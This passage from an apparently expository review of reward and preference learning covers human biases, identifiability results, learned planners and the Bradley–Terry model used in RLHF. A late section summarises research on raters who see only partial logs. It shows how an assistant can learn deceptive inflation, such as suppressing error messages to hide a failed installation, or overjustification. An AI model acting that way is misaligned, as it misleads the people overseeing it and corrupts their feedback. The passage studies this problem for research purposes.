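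Let L(R) be the average log-probability that the assumed planner gives to the person's choices if the reward function is R. The analyst picks the R̂ with the highest L. Strong log-concavity means that L falls away from its peak in every direction, with a curvature of at least some c > 0. Moving from R̂ to the true R\* must then lower L by at least (c/2)‖R̂ − R\*‖². It cannot lower L by more than the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another) between the person's real choices and those that the assumed planner would make with R\*, because no model can fit the choices better than their real frequencies do. Putting the two together gives

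‖R̂ − R\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · KL.

The squared error in the reward is therefore at most proportional to the error in the model, and shrinks to zero with it.

The television example meets the assumption if the analyst knows that television is worth 0.3 and that b lies between 0 and 1. With β = 10, c is about 0.2, so the factor 2/c is about 10. Suppose the analyst ignores a slight present bias, a factor of 0.95. The divergence is then about 0.00065, and the bound limits the error in the estimate of b to at most 0.08. The actual error is 0.045. For the present-bias factor of 0.3, the divergence is about 2.6 and the bound allows an error of about 5, which is uninformative because b has to lie between 0 and 1.

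If the analyst doesn't know what television is worth, the bound disappears. The evening record determines only the difference t − 0.9b, so L is flat along a line of values and c is zero. This is the main reason the two papers sound so different. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which excludes the ambiguity that potential shaping creates. Skalse and Abate let the analyst choose any of the reward functions that fit equally well, and Ana's 180 and −199 lie along one of the flat directions. Skalse and Abate object that the uniqueness assumption fails in most real cases, that strong log-concavity is hard to interpret, and that Hong and colleagues explicitly leave open whether to expect it to hold.

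The papers also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the ordinary distance between the numbers in two reward functions, so a function that puts the bakery ahead by 0.01 is almost the same as one that puts it behind by 0.01, whereas Skalse and Abate treat the two as opposites. For a helper choosing between these two routes, the ordinary distance is the better measure, because Ana cares about how much she loses.

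A nearly right model of human error is enough in the television example. Suppose the analyst knows that the watcher has present bias but misjudges the factor. The estimate of b will be 0.27 divided by the assumed factor. If the analyst assumes 0.35 instead of 0.3, b comes out at 0.77, and any assumed factor below 0.81 leads to the right advice. The analyst has to know what kind of mistake the person makes and that it is fairly large, but doesn't need a precise estimate of its size. Shah's hope of starting with a crude model and improving it looks sensible here.

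But the analyst can't check how close the model is, because the divergence in the bound compares the person's choices with those the assumed planner would make under the true reward function, which the analyst doesn't know. The rational model reproduces the 64% exactly with b = 0.27, but with the true b of 0.9 it would predict television on fewer than one evening in a hundred. According to the theorem, better models of people lead to better estimates of what they want, but the analyst can't tell from the record of evenings which models are better.

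### Experiments

Most of the experiments date from 2021 and 2022 and use small simulated worlds. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various biases in randomly generated MDPs and a driving task. When the inference algorithm had the correct model of the bias, some biases made the reward harder to infer and others made it easier, because a biased person's behaviour can reveal more about the reward than a rational person's. When the algorithm instead assumed that everyone was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its estimates became much worse, and this loss of accuracy was much larger than the differences between biases.

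In one simulation, a person who looks at most four steps ahead moves through a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. The person sees only the bottom reward and goes there. A Boltzmann-rational person would do so only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one, so an algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that this is the case. The inference may be far from the truth, because the person never considered the top reward.

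Hong and colleagues tested their theory in small gridworlds and in Lunar Lander, a game used to test control algorithms, with both simulated and human data, and report that the results agree with it. Reviewing this work later in 2024, Skalse and Abate noted that Chan and colleagues had also found smaller errors in the reward when the model of the person was less wrong. In the environments tested so far, these findings support the proportional picture over the catastrophic one. They don't apply to Bob, because in a simulation the experimenters decide in advance what the person really wants.

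### Discounting suspect judgements

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem in language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. The usual method assumes Boltzmann-rational judges with one fixed β. Horter and colleagues instead use another language model to estimate how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced each judgement, and lower β for judgements that seem biased, towards 0 if a bias is almost certain.

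They tested this on two sets of questions that tend to trigger biases, one with 205 and the other with 30,000, using simulated judges who preferred the biased answer 75% of the time. They report that the trained model chose unbiased answers significantly more often than one trained in the usual way, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

The method still treats errors as noise, but lets the amount of noise vary from case to case. If three judges in four prefer the wrong answer, the learned reward will put the right answer ahead only if the sound judgements get a β more than three times as high as the biased ones. The result therefore depends on the language model that identifies the biases, and this model was sometimes systematically wrong about which of two answers was biased. Horter and colleagues corrected it with 20 labelled examples for each type of bias, reversing its output where necessary.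 That works for mistakes about probability, because an experimenter can look up the correct answer. To label 20 of the television watcher's evenings in the same way, someone would first have to decide what the person wants.

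## Learning human biases along with the reward

Horter and colleagues needed outside labels to identify which judgements were biased. Several other groups have tried to infer the bias from the behaviour itself, by estimating a person's planner and reward function together. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that this cannot work if the observer allows every possible planner, so each group rules some out. The restrictions range from a short list of named biases to little more than the assumption that people play games to win.

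### A short list of biases

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allowed for two kinds of error, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 (3.44 against 3.23). On day 30, the person changes their mind and takes the $100. Naive discounters don't foresee these reversals, while sophisticated ones do and plan around them.

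In this model, an explanation of someone's behaviour specifies how much they like each option, what they believe about the world, how noisy their choices are, and whether and how they discount hyperbolically. The algorithm starts by treating all values within fixed limits as equally likely. It then calculates how probable the observed actions are under each explanation and updates by Bayes' rule.

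In the examples, people walk through a small grid of streets to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she could have gone to a nearer branch. The algorithm infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is a naive discounter who prefers the café, though not by enough to resist the doughnuts. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the shop, as a sophisticated discounter would. If the algorithm doesn't assume that Beth knows which places are open, it finds another explanation, that she was heading to a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed.

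In a third example, someone eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that they prefer doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café.

Evans and colleagues then showed the same walks to people. In one experiment, 120 people rated possible explanations and gave the highest ratings to those about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another, 71 people wrote their own explanations, and the three most common kinds were the three that the model scored highest. In the last, 50 people judged the person with three lunches, and 27 of them (54%) thought that person preferred the café. This does little to confirm the model's 0.59, because the paper's margin of 7 points includes an even split, and the usual 95% margin would be about 14 points if each person answered once.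 The result is better evidence against the rule that people prefer whatever they choose most often, since about half the judges rejected it.

These experiments test whether the algorithm interprets behaviour as people do. They can't show that either interpretation is right, because there is no independent fact about what a figure on a grid prefers. Evans and colleagues assume that people judge preferences well in simple, familiar situations, and they say that finding another standard is a priority for later work.

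The model excludes anti-rational explanations by assumption. Its noise parameter ranges from purely random choice to perfect maximisation, so nobody in the model pursues the opposite of what they like. An observer can test whether one of the model's biases fits the observed behaviour better than another, and whether any of them fits well, but no observed behaviour could justify excluding anti-rational planners.

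### Asking a day ahead

A list with only two entries can still be useful. On any single evening, the rational pair (television worth 0.3, sleep 0.2) and the present-biased pair (television worth 0.3, sleep 0.9, and everything in the future multiplied by 0.3) predict the same choice. As with the offer to lock the television, they disagree if the observer asks on Monday what the person would like to do on Tuesday. The table also includes two other explanations:

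| Explanation | Television on Tuesday, seen from Monday | Early night on Tuesday, seen from Monday | Request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.162 | Television |
| Present-biased | 0.3 × 0.27 = 0.081 | 0.3 × 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.219 | Early night |
| Rational, but Tuesday's programmes are worth only 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.162 | Early night |
| Rational, but with different wants each day | 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 | 0.81 × 0.27 = 0.219 | Early night |

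If the person asks for an early night, the observer can reject the first row. Of the original two pairs, this leaves the present-biased one, but only if the reward function doesn't depend on the date.

An unbiased person who finds Tuesday's programmes dull would also watch on Monday and ask for an early night on Tuesday. The observer can test this explanation by letting the person choose again on Tuesday. If they watch, Tuesday's television must have been worth more than 0.18 to them, and the explanation fails.

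The last row passes that test. In this account, the person plans perfectly, but their wants change every midnight. On Monday they care about everything later only 0.3 times as much as they will when it arrives, so Tuesday's television is worth 0.09 to them and a good night's sleep 0.27. On Tuesday, television that evening is worth 0.3. The present bias produces the same numbers, but here they are part of the reward function instead of an error, so the two accounts predict the same answer to every possible question. They differ on whether the person made a mistake on Tuesday. A helper who believes in the bias should send them to bed, while one who believes that their wants changed might think Tuesday's wants are the ones to satisfy.

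So the day-ahead question identifies the bias only if the observer assumes that the person's wants stay the same while their choices change. This assumption is close to Armstrong's example of a normative assumption, that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. Most people would accept it for sleep and television, but they might hesitate if the person had asked at 20 for something to happen to them at 60.

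### When the observer knows the discounting

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* studies what an observer could learn if told the bias in advance. Skalse and Abate give the example of joining a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits a step after that are worth 30. Someone who divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t values the plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks better than going home, which is worth 0. Once they have joined, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

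Exponential discounting, the kind used in an ordinary MDP, is the only kind that never produces such a reversal. With any other kind, it isn't obvious what choosing well means, and Skalse and Abate define three possibilities. A resolute person keeps to the plan that looked best at the start, so they join and exercise. A naive person joins and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that they would go home, so they never join. Each type also has a noisy version, similar to the Boltzmann-rational model.

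If the observer knows the person's discounting and noise, and whether the person is naive or sophisticated, the person's policy determines the reward function up to a modified form of potential shaping, with one free number per state. This is much less useful than the similar result for ordinary noisy choosers, where shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Modified shaping leaves the biased person's behavior unchanged but may change the best policy for someone without the bias.

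Skalse and Abate prove that if a person discounts the first step by a different factor from the γ that a helper wants to use, then for every true reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under γ. This holds in any environment where every episode ends and the person has some influence over where they go. If the discount factors match at the first step but differ later, the problem still arises in at least some environments.

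The television watcher shows why. Suppose the observer knows that β is 10 and the bias factor is 0.3, and sees the person watch on 64% of evenings. It follows that t − 0.27b = 0.057, where t is the worth of television and b that of sleep. The true values, t = 0.3 and b = 0.9, satisfy this equation. So do t = 0.057 and b = 0, which describe someone who mildly likes television and doesn't care about sleep. A helper who wants to undo the bias has to compare t with 0.9b, and would send the person with the true values to bed but leave the other alone. The ambiguity matters only for correcting the bias, because both pairs of values give the same predictions for similar evenings.

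These theorems concern behaviour in a single environment, and the day-ahead question helps here too. The present bias in the example shrinks all future rewards by the same factor, so it can't reverse the order of tomorrow's options. The person asks for the early night on about 80% of days, so the observer can conclude that 0.9b is greater than t for any factor between 0 and 1. A true hyperbolic discounter also distinguishes tomorrow from the day after, so the observer would have to ask further ahead.

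The observer could test some of these models' assumptions. Gym records would help separate naive discounters, who join and stay away, from sophisticated ones, who never join. But a sophisticated discounter who never joins behaves much like someone who sees no point in exercise. Skalse and Abate leave open which of their three types describes people best.

### A planner learned from examples

Any list of biases will leave some out. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. An observer whose list contained only hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and a machine trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

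Rohin Shah and his co-authors therefore let a neural network learn the planner. They used a value iteration network, which takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Its layers imitate the standard calculation of long-run values by repeatedly updating each state's value from the values of its neighbours. Because the network is differentiable, gradient descent can fit the person's behaviour by adjusting either the network, with the rewards fixed, or the rewards, with the network fixed.

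The researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. They recognised that this assumption still allows the reversed pairs, so they tried two additional assumptions, with an algorithm for each.

The first algorithm assumes that the observer knows what the person wants in some tasks. It trains the network on 7,000 such tasks, freezes it, and then infers the rewards in 1,000 others. The second algorithm assumes that the person is close to optimal. It trains the network to imitate 7,000 simulated perfect planners, and then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 examples of the person's behaviour, without knowing any of the rewards. Nothing in this second step keeps the network's planning near optimal, so the algorithm relies on gradient descent finding a good fit close to where it started.

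They tested both algorithms in 14-by-14 mazes with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. The simulated people were a perfect planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic planner who saw only nearby rewards, and two who misjudged how reliably their moves would work, one overconfident and one underconfident. Each also had a noisy version, making twelve in all. The score is the percentage of the greatest possible reward that a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred rewards:

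| Method | Perfect planner | Naive discounter | Noisy naive discounter | Noisy overconfident planner | Average of all twelve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network that assumes perfect choice | 87.3 | 86.4 | 52.8 | 7.0 | 67.0 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 73.9 | 74.4 | 77.3 | 84.1 | 79.7 |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 86.9 | 91.1 | 98.5 | 79.2 | 89.5 |
| Learned planner, starting near optimality | 88.5 | 87.5 | 75.8 | 86.3 | 86.4 |
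| Learned planner, no starting point | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planner that assumes near-perfect choice | 98.1 | 96.1 | 47.7 | 8.7 | 71.9 |

On average, both algorithms beat networks that assumed a fixed model of the person. Knowing some of the rewards helped especially when the person was a noisy discounter.

The row for the planner with no starting point illustrates the impossibility result. This version, which learned the planner and rewards together from scratch, was the best at predicting what the perfect planner would do when the walls moved, with an accuracy of 72% against 64% for the version that started near optimality. It also predicted the noise-free biased planners best. Yet its inferred rewards were almost useless, earning the same 2.6% for all twelve people. Someone choosing between the two versions by predictive accuracy alone would have picked the one that had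 learned nothing useful about what people wanted.

Shah and colleagues judged their findings mixed. In their view, learning the planner helped much less than replacing exact calculation with an approximate network hurt. They concluded that for the foreseeable future, machines will need a middle ground between flexible learning and assumptions about known biases. Exact calculation scored 98.1% on the perfect planner, but that is the person it describes correctly. It also did well on the biased people without noise, perhaps because anyone who ends up at the best square shows the observer where it is, whatever mistakes they make on the way. It often failed with noisy people, and both learned planners did better across all twelve people.

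An observer could partly test the assumption of a constant planner by training the network on some of the tasks with known rewards and checking its predictions on the others. Shah and colleagues call the assumption strong, since people probably use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task. Accurate predictions would not show that the person plans the same way on tasks with unknown rewards, which are the ones that matter. The assumption that the person is close to optimal is even harder to test, because measuring how far someone falls short of optimal requires knowing what they were trying to do.

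### Biased people can be easier to read

The neural network might have caused the weak results, so *Human irrationality* measured how much an observer could gain from a perfect model of the person's bias. The paper modeled each bias as a change to one part of the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the highest available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. For example, a person with an illusion of control uses the wrong transition probabilities, a loss-averse person distorts the rewards, and a person who judges an experience by its best moment replaces the sum with a maximum.

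The authors expected rational people to be the easiest to learn from. In their random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions, the observer knew the correct model of the bias and saw up to 30 steps of behaviour. For seven of the eight kinds of bias, all except loss aversion, at least one strength of the bias revealed more about the rewards than rational behaviour did. Fairly strong optimism about outcomes was the most informative.

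The evening choice shows how this can happen. Suppose the observer knows that television is worth 0.3 but not whether sleep is worth 0.5 or 0.9. A rational person goes to bed in either case, because 0.45 and 0.81 are both more than 0.3. The choice therefore doesn't reveal the value of sleep. Someone who multiplies those future values by 0.4 compares television with 0.18 or 0.324, and so watches television if sleep is worth 0.5 and goes to bed if it is worth 0.9. An observer who knows about the bias learns the value of sleep from a single evening.

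In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into traffic under one of four possible reward settings, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed, among other things. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so an observer learned almost nothing about which one the driver had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. From this driver, the observer gained about half the information needed to tell the four settings apart.

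Chan and colleagues also proved that the advantage can be as large as possible. In some environments, a rational person's behaviour gives no information about their reward function, while some irrational person's behaviour identifies it completely. They acknowledge that this irrational person is contrived, since they chose the planner to be informative. They proved the same for Boltzmann-rational people in a family of simple choices with one state and two actions, where lapses are informative in the way that Ana's were.

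All these gains are for an observer who already knows the planner, including its sign. The results therefore show that a good model of people's errors helps, but not how to get one.

A rough model may be enough for some purposes. When the simulated observer assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, it often did much better than when it assumed Boltzmann rationality. It also did better than under that assumption when it confused a steep discount rate with a short planning horizon, two kinds of short-sightedness. According to the paper, though, learning more from a biased person than from a rational one still requires a precise model.

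The researchers did not test any of this on people. Participants could describe their own reward functions, but the experimenters could not know whether the descriptions were free of the same biases. If they wrongly trusted the descriptions, they "would remain deluded about the subjects' true preferences". The researchers hope for user studies, and suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. The experimenters would then know the planner, because they would have chosen it.

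### Decisions under uncertainty

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, also found that a complication can help the observer, in this case the decision maker's uncertainty about the facts. Suppose an emergency doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The loss from treating someone who isn't having one is c, and the loss from failing to treat someone who is having one is 1 − c. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If a doctor following this rule treats everyone whose risk is above 20% and nobody whose risk is below it, then c = 0.2, and the doctor considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

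If the diagnosis were always certain, every doctor would treat exactly the patients who needed it, whatever value they gave to c, and no number of decisions would reveal it. Laidlaw and Russell prove this, and they calculate how many uncertain decisions are enough. To estimate c to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the observer needs

log(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how common patients with a risk close to c are. If risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p_c = 1, and 74 decisions give an estimate within 0.05 with 95% confidence. No method could need many fewer.

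The doctor doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, but makes the best decisions possible with them. If the observer knows this, the same formula applies, using the probabilities the doctor would work out from those two measurements. Even if the observer doesn't know which measurements the doctor ignores, the decisions can reveal both those measurements and c, because the doctor's choice of treatment doesn't vary with a test result the doctor ignores. This takes more data, with the number of decisions needed growing as 1/ε². It also requires a technical condition, which is roughly that two doctors with different costs who ignore different things don't make the same decisions.

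Here the observer learns both a systematic error and a preference from the same behaviour. This depends on the doctor considering too few rules but choosing the best of them. Laidlaw and Russell show that if the observer assumes only that the doctor's losses are close to the minimum, even unlimited data may leave c undetermined. This matches the finding that a margin on regret still allows many absurd explanations.

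Two other assumptions matter at least as much. One is that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one, which keeps c between 0 and 1. Without it, the same decisions would also fit a doctor who wants heart attacks to go untreated but reliably does the opposite of what they want. The other is that the doctor knows the true probabilities. A doctor who starts treating at a risk of 20% might have c = 0.2 and judge risks correctly, or have c = 0.4 and believe every risk is twice its true value.

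An observer can test the second assumption by asking doctors for their estimates and comparing them with what happened to the patients. This would be important for one use that Laidlaw and Russell propose, checking whether a doctor weighs errors differently for patients with and without insurance. Different thresholds could mean that the doctor cares less about one group or misjudges that group's risks. Better statistics would correct the misjudgment but not the unequal concern. Decision records can't be used to test the first assumption, though nobody would think such a test necessary for an ordinary doctor.

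### Tasks with known payoffs

The observer can also assume the reward function to learn about the planner, as Anderson and colleagues did with tennis servers. In the model Rawat and Rust describe, the state is the score within a game, and the reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it.

More often, economists make the opposite assumption, called rational expectations, that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. They estimate those probabilities from data and then infer the rewards. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong assumption. An economist who makes it would have to explain a badly aimed serve by saying that the player likes serving there.

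Knowing the reward alone doesn't determine the beliefs. Suppose a player with β = 10 serves wide 73% of the time on a single deciding point and down the middle otherwise. The log odds are 1, so the player believes the wide serve's chance of winning is 0.1 higher. The player could believe the chances are 0.65 and 0.55, or 0.35 and 0.25. The tennis study also had to restrict the form the beliefs could take, and an error in that restriction would look like an error in the player's beliefs.

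The premise that players want to win every game can be partly tested. A player who is about to lose a set may ease off to save energy for the next one. An observer who gave every game a reward of 1 would mistake this for a false belief about where to serve. The observer could check whether players serve differently when a game matters less, and could add the later sets to the model. But the observer would then be assuming that players want to win the match, instead of assuming that they want to win every game.

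Known payoffs also settle the sign of the reward, which none of the other assumptions do. If everyone agrees that a player wants to win or that a worker wants to be paid, the observer can't negate the rewards, so the anti-rational planner predicts that the player will lose on purpose. A planner that stays constant across tasks then carries the right sign into tasks where the reward is unknown, which is how the first algorithm in Shah et al. avoids the reversed pair.

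Someone could still propose a planner that is sensible about money and reversed about everything else. A preference for simple explanations now counts slightly against that planner, because it needs an extra clause to say where the reversal begins. Simplicity counts less clearly against a planner that is sensible about money and otherwise does what the person does. Kokotajlo and Armstrong disagreed about whether such a planner is simpler than a sensible planner with real preferences.

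Suppose an experimenter offers the television watcher a choice between €3 tonight and a larger sum tomorrow, and the watcher starts choosing to wait when the larger sum reaches about €11. They are therefore multiplying tomorrow's money by about 0.27, which is the ordinary discount of 0.9 times a bias of 0.3. The observer can combine this factor with the records of evening choices and day-ahead requests to work out that sleep is worth three times as much to the watcher as television, and that they should go to bed.

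This calculation assumes that the person is as impatient about sleep as about money. They might not be, since they can save the €3 for another day, while television is over by midnight. If they were patient about money and impatient only about television, the calibration would find no bias. The experimenter could check whether the factor stays the same across other tasks with agreed payoffs, such as puzzles, games and paid chores, but checking it for sleep would require already knowing what sleep is worth to the person.

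## Rewards learned from human comparisons

Language model developers rarely have a task with an agreed payoff, such as the €3 offered to the television watcher. They usually rely on RLHF, which fits a reward function to people's choices between two answers and trains the model to score highly on it. These choices are behaviour, like Ana's evenings, so the developers have to assume a planner for the people choosing.

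### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It is the formula that Skalse and colleagues used for noisy judges of episodes, with β = 1 and a single reward for each answer. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, a rater prefers A with probability

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) derives this from economists' model of noisy choice, in which a momentary shock shifts the appeal of each option. If the shocks follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the difference between two of them follows the logistic curve σ.

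If the planner is right, the log odds of choosing A over B equal the gap between their rewards, so if raters prefer A 73% of the time, A is worth about 1 more than B. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows that when a chain of comparisons links every answer to every other, the log odds determine all the rewards up to a single added constant. If raters only compare answers to the same question, each question has its own constant, and the data can't be used to tell whether a good poem is worth more than a good recipe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the general rule that comparisons identify only those parts of a reward function that affect the differences between the answers people compare. This ambiguity doesn't matter to a developer who wants the best answer to each question. For longer tasks, Skalse and colleagues' theorem on ideal comparisons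 gives a similar guarantee.

The model also implies that reward gaps add up, which can be checked against data. If A beats B with log odds of 1 and B beats C with log odds of 1, then A must beat C with log odds of 2, or 88% of the time. Xing tested this on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. After removing ties and rarely compared pairs, he had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 language models. The best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log odds unexplained. Sampling noise alone would leave about 2.5% unexplained, and a share as large as 4.2% would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

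These votes deviate slightly from the Bradley–Terry model, and the result is weaker when ties count as half a win for each side. The votes also mix different voters and questions, which could produce the same deviation even if every voter followed the model. A closer fit would not have ruled out reversed raters, because their log odds are also additive.

### Close calls and hidden differences

Raters who split evenly between two answers may think them equally good, or they may have missed a serious flaw in one because it would have taken half an hour to find. Xing calls these cases "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". The Bradley–Terry model represents both as a small reward gap.

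To separate them he borrows a model from economics in which information is costly. Let ω stand for the facts that determine which answer is better, and let u(A, ω) be the rater's payoff from choosing A when those are the facts. By deciding how carefully to look, the rater in effect sets a probability π(A | ω) of choosing A for each possible ω. Careful reading ties the choice more closely to the facts, and the rater pays κ for each unit of that dependence. At the best compromise between payoff and effort, the quantity

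u(A, ω) − κ ln[π(A | ω) / π̄(A)]

has the same value for A as for B, since otherwise the rater could gain by moving some probability from one answer to the other. Here π̄(A) is how often the rater chooses A overall, across all possible facts. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives

ln[π(A | ω) / π(B | ω)] = ln[π̄(A) / π̄(B)] + (1/κ)[u(A, ω) − u(B, ω)].

The last bracket is the reward gap Δ that a rater would report after thinking the matter through. The factor 1/κ is attention, β, and the remaining term is a default leaning, η, towards one answer whatever the facts. In short,

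log odds = η + βΔ.

Xing then lets η also include the influence of an answer's position, length or format, and lets both η and β vary between comparisons. He acknowledges that in this wider use the formula is an assumption, which the derivation makes plausible.

Now suppose 73% of raters choose A, so the log odds are about 1. All of these explanations fit:

| Reward gap Δ | Attention β | Default leaning η | Why 73% choose A |
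| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | A is somewhat better, and raters can tell |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | A is far better, but the difference is hard to see |
| −2 | 1 | 3 | B is better, but A is the kind of answer raters lean towards |
| Anything | 0 | 1 | Raters don't look, and lean towards A |

With a gap of −2, attention of 1 and a leaning of 3, the log odds are 3 − 2 = 1, the same as in the plain Bradley–Terry explanation. A developer who trained a model on these choices would teach it to write answers like A, even though raters who thought it through would want answers like B.

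Xing proves that this can always happen. For any rewards and any levels of attention, setting each default leaning to the observed log odds minus βΔ reproduces every choice frequency. More votes don't help, and neither does a larger reward model or a Bayesian prior that ignores the distinction. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, and a rater who pays no attention corresponds to their indifferent planner. Xing's formula excludes anti-rational raters because β cannot be negative, but in any single comparison a strong enough default leaning has the same effect as a reversed sign.

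If an analyst assumes that there are no default leanings, the majority is right about every pair, and only the sizes of the gaps remain unknown. Even then, a Bradley–Terry fit can put the answers in the wrong order. Suppose answers A, B and C are really worth 2, 1 and 0. B's advantage over C is obvious, so 73% of raters choose B, but A's advantages over B and C are subtle, so only 55% choose A in each comparison. If raters compare the three pairs equally often, the fitted scores are about 0.52 for A, 0.63 for B and 0 for C. B scores highest because its large majority over C raises its score.

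The check on adding up would expose this case, because A's lead over B and B's lead over C imply a much larger lead for A over C than the raters gave it. It would not expose a bias towards some feature of the answers themselves. If each answer's surface appeal, such as a confident tone, adds to its reward, the log odds still add up perfectly, and the fitted score is β times the true reward plus the appeal. Randomizing the order of the answers cancels a bias towards the one on the left, but not a bias towards confidence, because the tone is part of the answer.

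Low attention increases the number of votes needed, even when there are no leanings and the analyst knows β. Under Xing's bound, it takes at least 324 votes to tell a gap of 1 from a gap of −1 with an error rate of at most 5% if β = 0.1. The number grows with 1/β², so halving attention quadruples it.

Xing suggests recording more than the vote, such as response times. He reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gap was known. The log odds of choosing the closer bar rose by 0.45 per unit of gap for the least sensitive person and by 2.70 for the most sensitive. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the gap, but response time carried some, since people averaged 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the largest gaps. Using response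 times adds the assumption that time relates to the reward gap for chatbot answers as it does for bars. I doubt this assumption carries over so easily, because large gaps between bars are easy to see, so the experiment cannot show how long people take when they fail to notice a large difference. For example, a rater who skims a fluent but wrong answer may decide quickly.

### Raters who see only part of the work

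Raters cannot see some differences, however carefully they look. For example, an AI agent may run dozens of commands and show its user only a short log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models a rater who sees only partial records like this, forms beliefs about what probably happened, and compares two records by their expected total reward under those beliefs. The rater is otherwise Boltzmann-rational.

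In their main example, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and a skipped one 0. If the log mentions neither success nor failure, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it skipped the step. The rater therefore values a silent log at −0.5 and a visible error at −5. A developer who applies the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to this rater's choices will infer that hiding the failure is much better than showing it.

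Lang and colleagues prove a general version for cases where the same events always produce the same record. Compared with a truly optimal policy, a policy that is optimal only for how things look to the rater must show either deceptive inflation or overjustification. Deceptive inflation means making the rater overestimate the policy's results more. Overjustification means giving up real reward so that the rater underestimates the results less, as when an assistant prints pages of unwanted detail to convince a sceptical rater.

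The obvious remedy is to include the rater's belief in the model, which assumes that the developer knows it. Even then, some ambiguity may remain. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, and the rater thinks the two cases equally likely. The developer can learn only their average reward from the comparisons. If the average is 5, the rewards could be 6 for the open method and 4 for the secretive one, or 0 and 10. The same problem arose with Ana's bakery, where the hours were uncertain and only a weighted average of two rewards affected her choices. Lang and colleagues prove that the comparisons determine the total rewards except for an added constant and any change that averages to zero under the rater's belief for every possible record. Unlike potential shaping, such a change can alter which policy is best.

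They tested the remedy on simulated raters in four small cases. The ordinary method found the best policy in none of them, and the method that used the rater's true belief found it in three. The theory predicted leftover ambiguity in the failed case and in one of the successes, which they attribute to luck. They also show that when no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred totals.

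Nobody knows what a real rater believes about everything an AI agent might have done, and Lang and colleagues doubt that people form such beliefs at all. They suggest modelling what raters expect about the few features that matter to them. A developer could test that part by asking raters what they think happened and comparing their answers with the full record. Lang and colleagues also suggest mixing in some expensive comparisons where the rater sees everything, or letting raters question the AI. Questioning the AI would require getting truthful answers from it, which is an unsolved problem.

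### Raters who want different things

Developers usually pool the votes of many raters and fit one reward function. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the votes but is missing from the data, such as a rater's identity, mood or biases.

They imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most of its users come from well-off families. Suppose the information is a slight nuisance to 80% of users, worth −1, and is worth 10 to the other 20%. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But if each user votes for the answer they prefer, 80% vote against mentioning the grant, so the Bradley–Terry model gives mentioning it a reward of ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.4 relative to leaving it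 out. If the information were worth only 2 to the poorer students, the average would be −0.4, but the votes would be the same.

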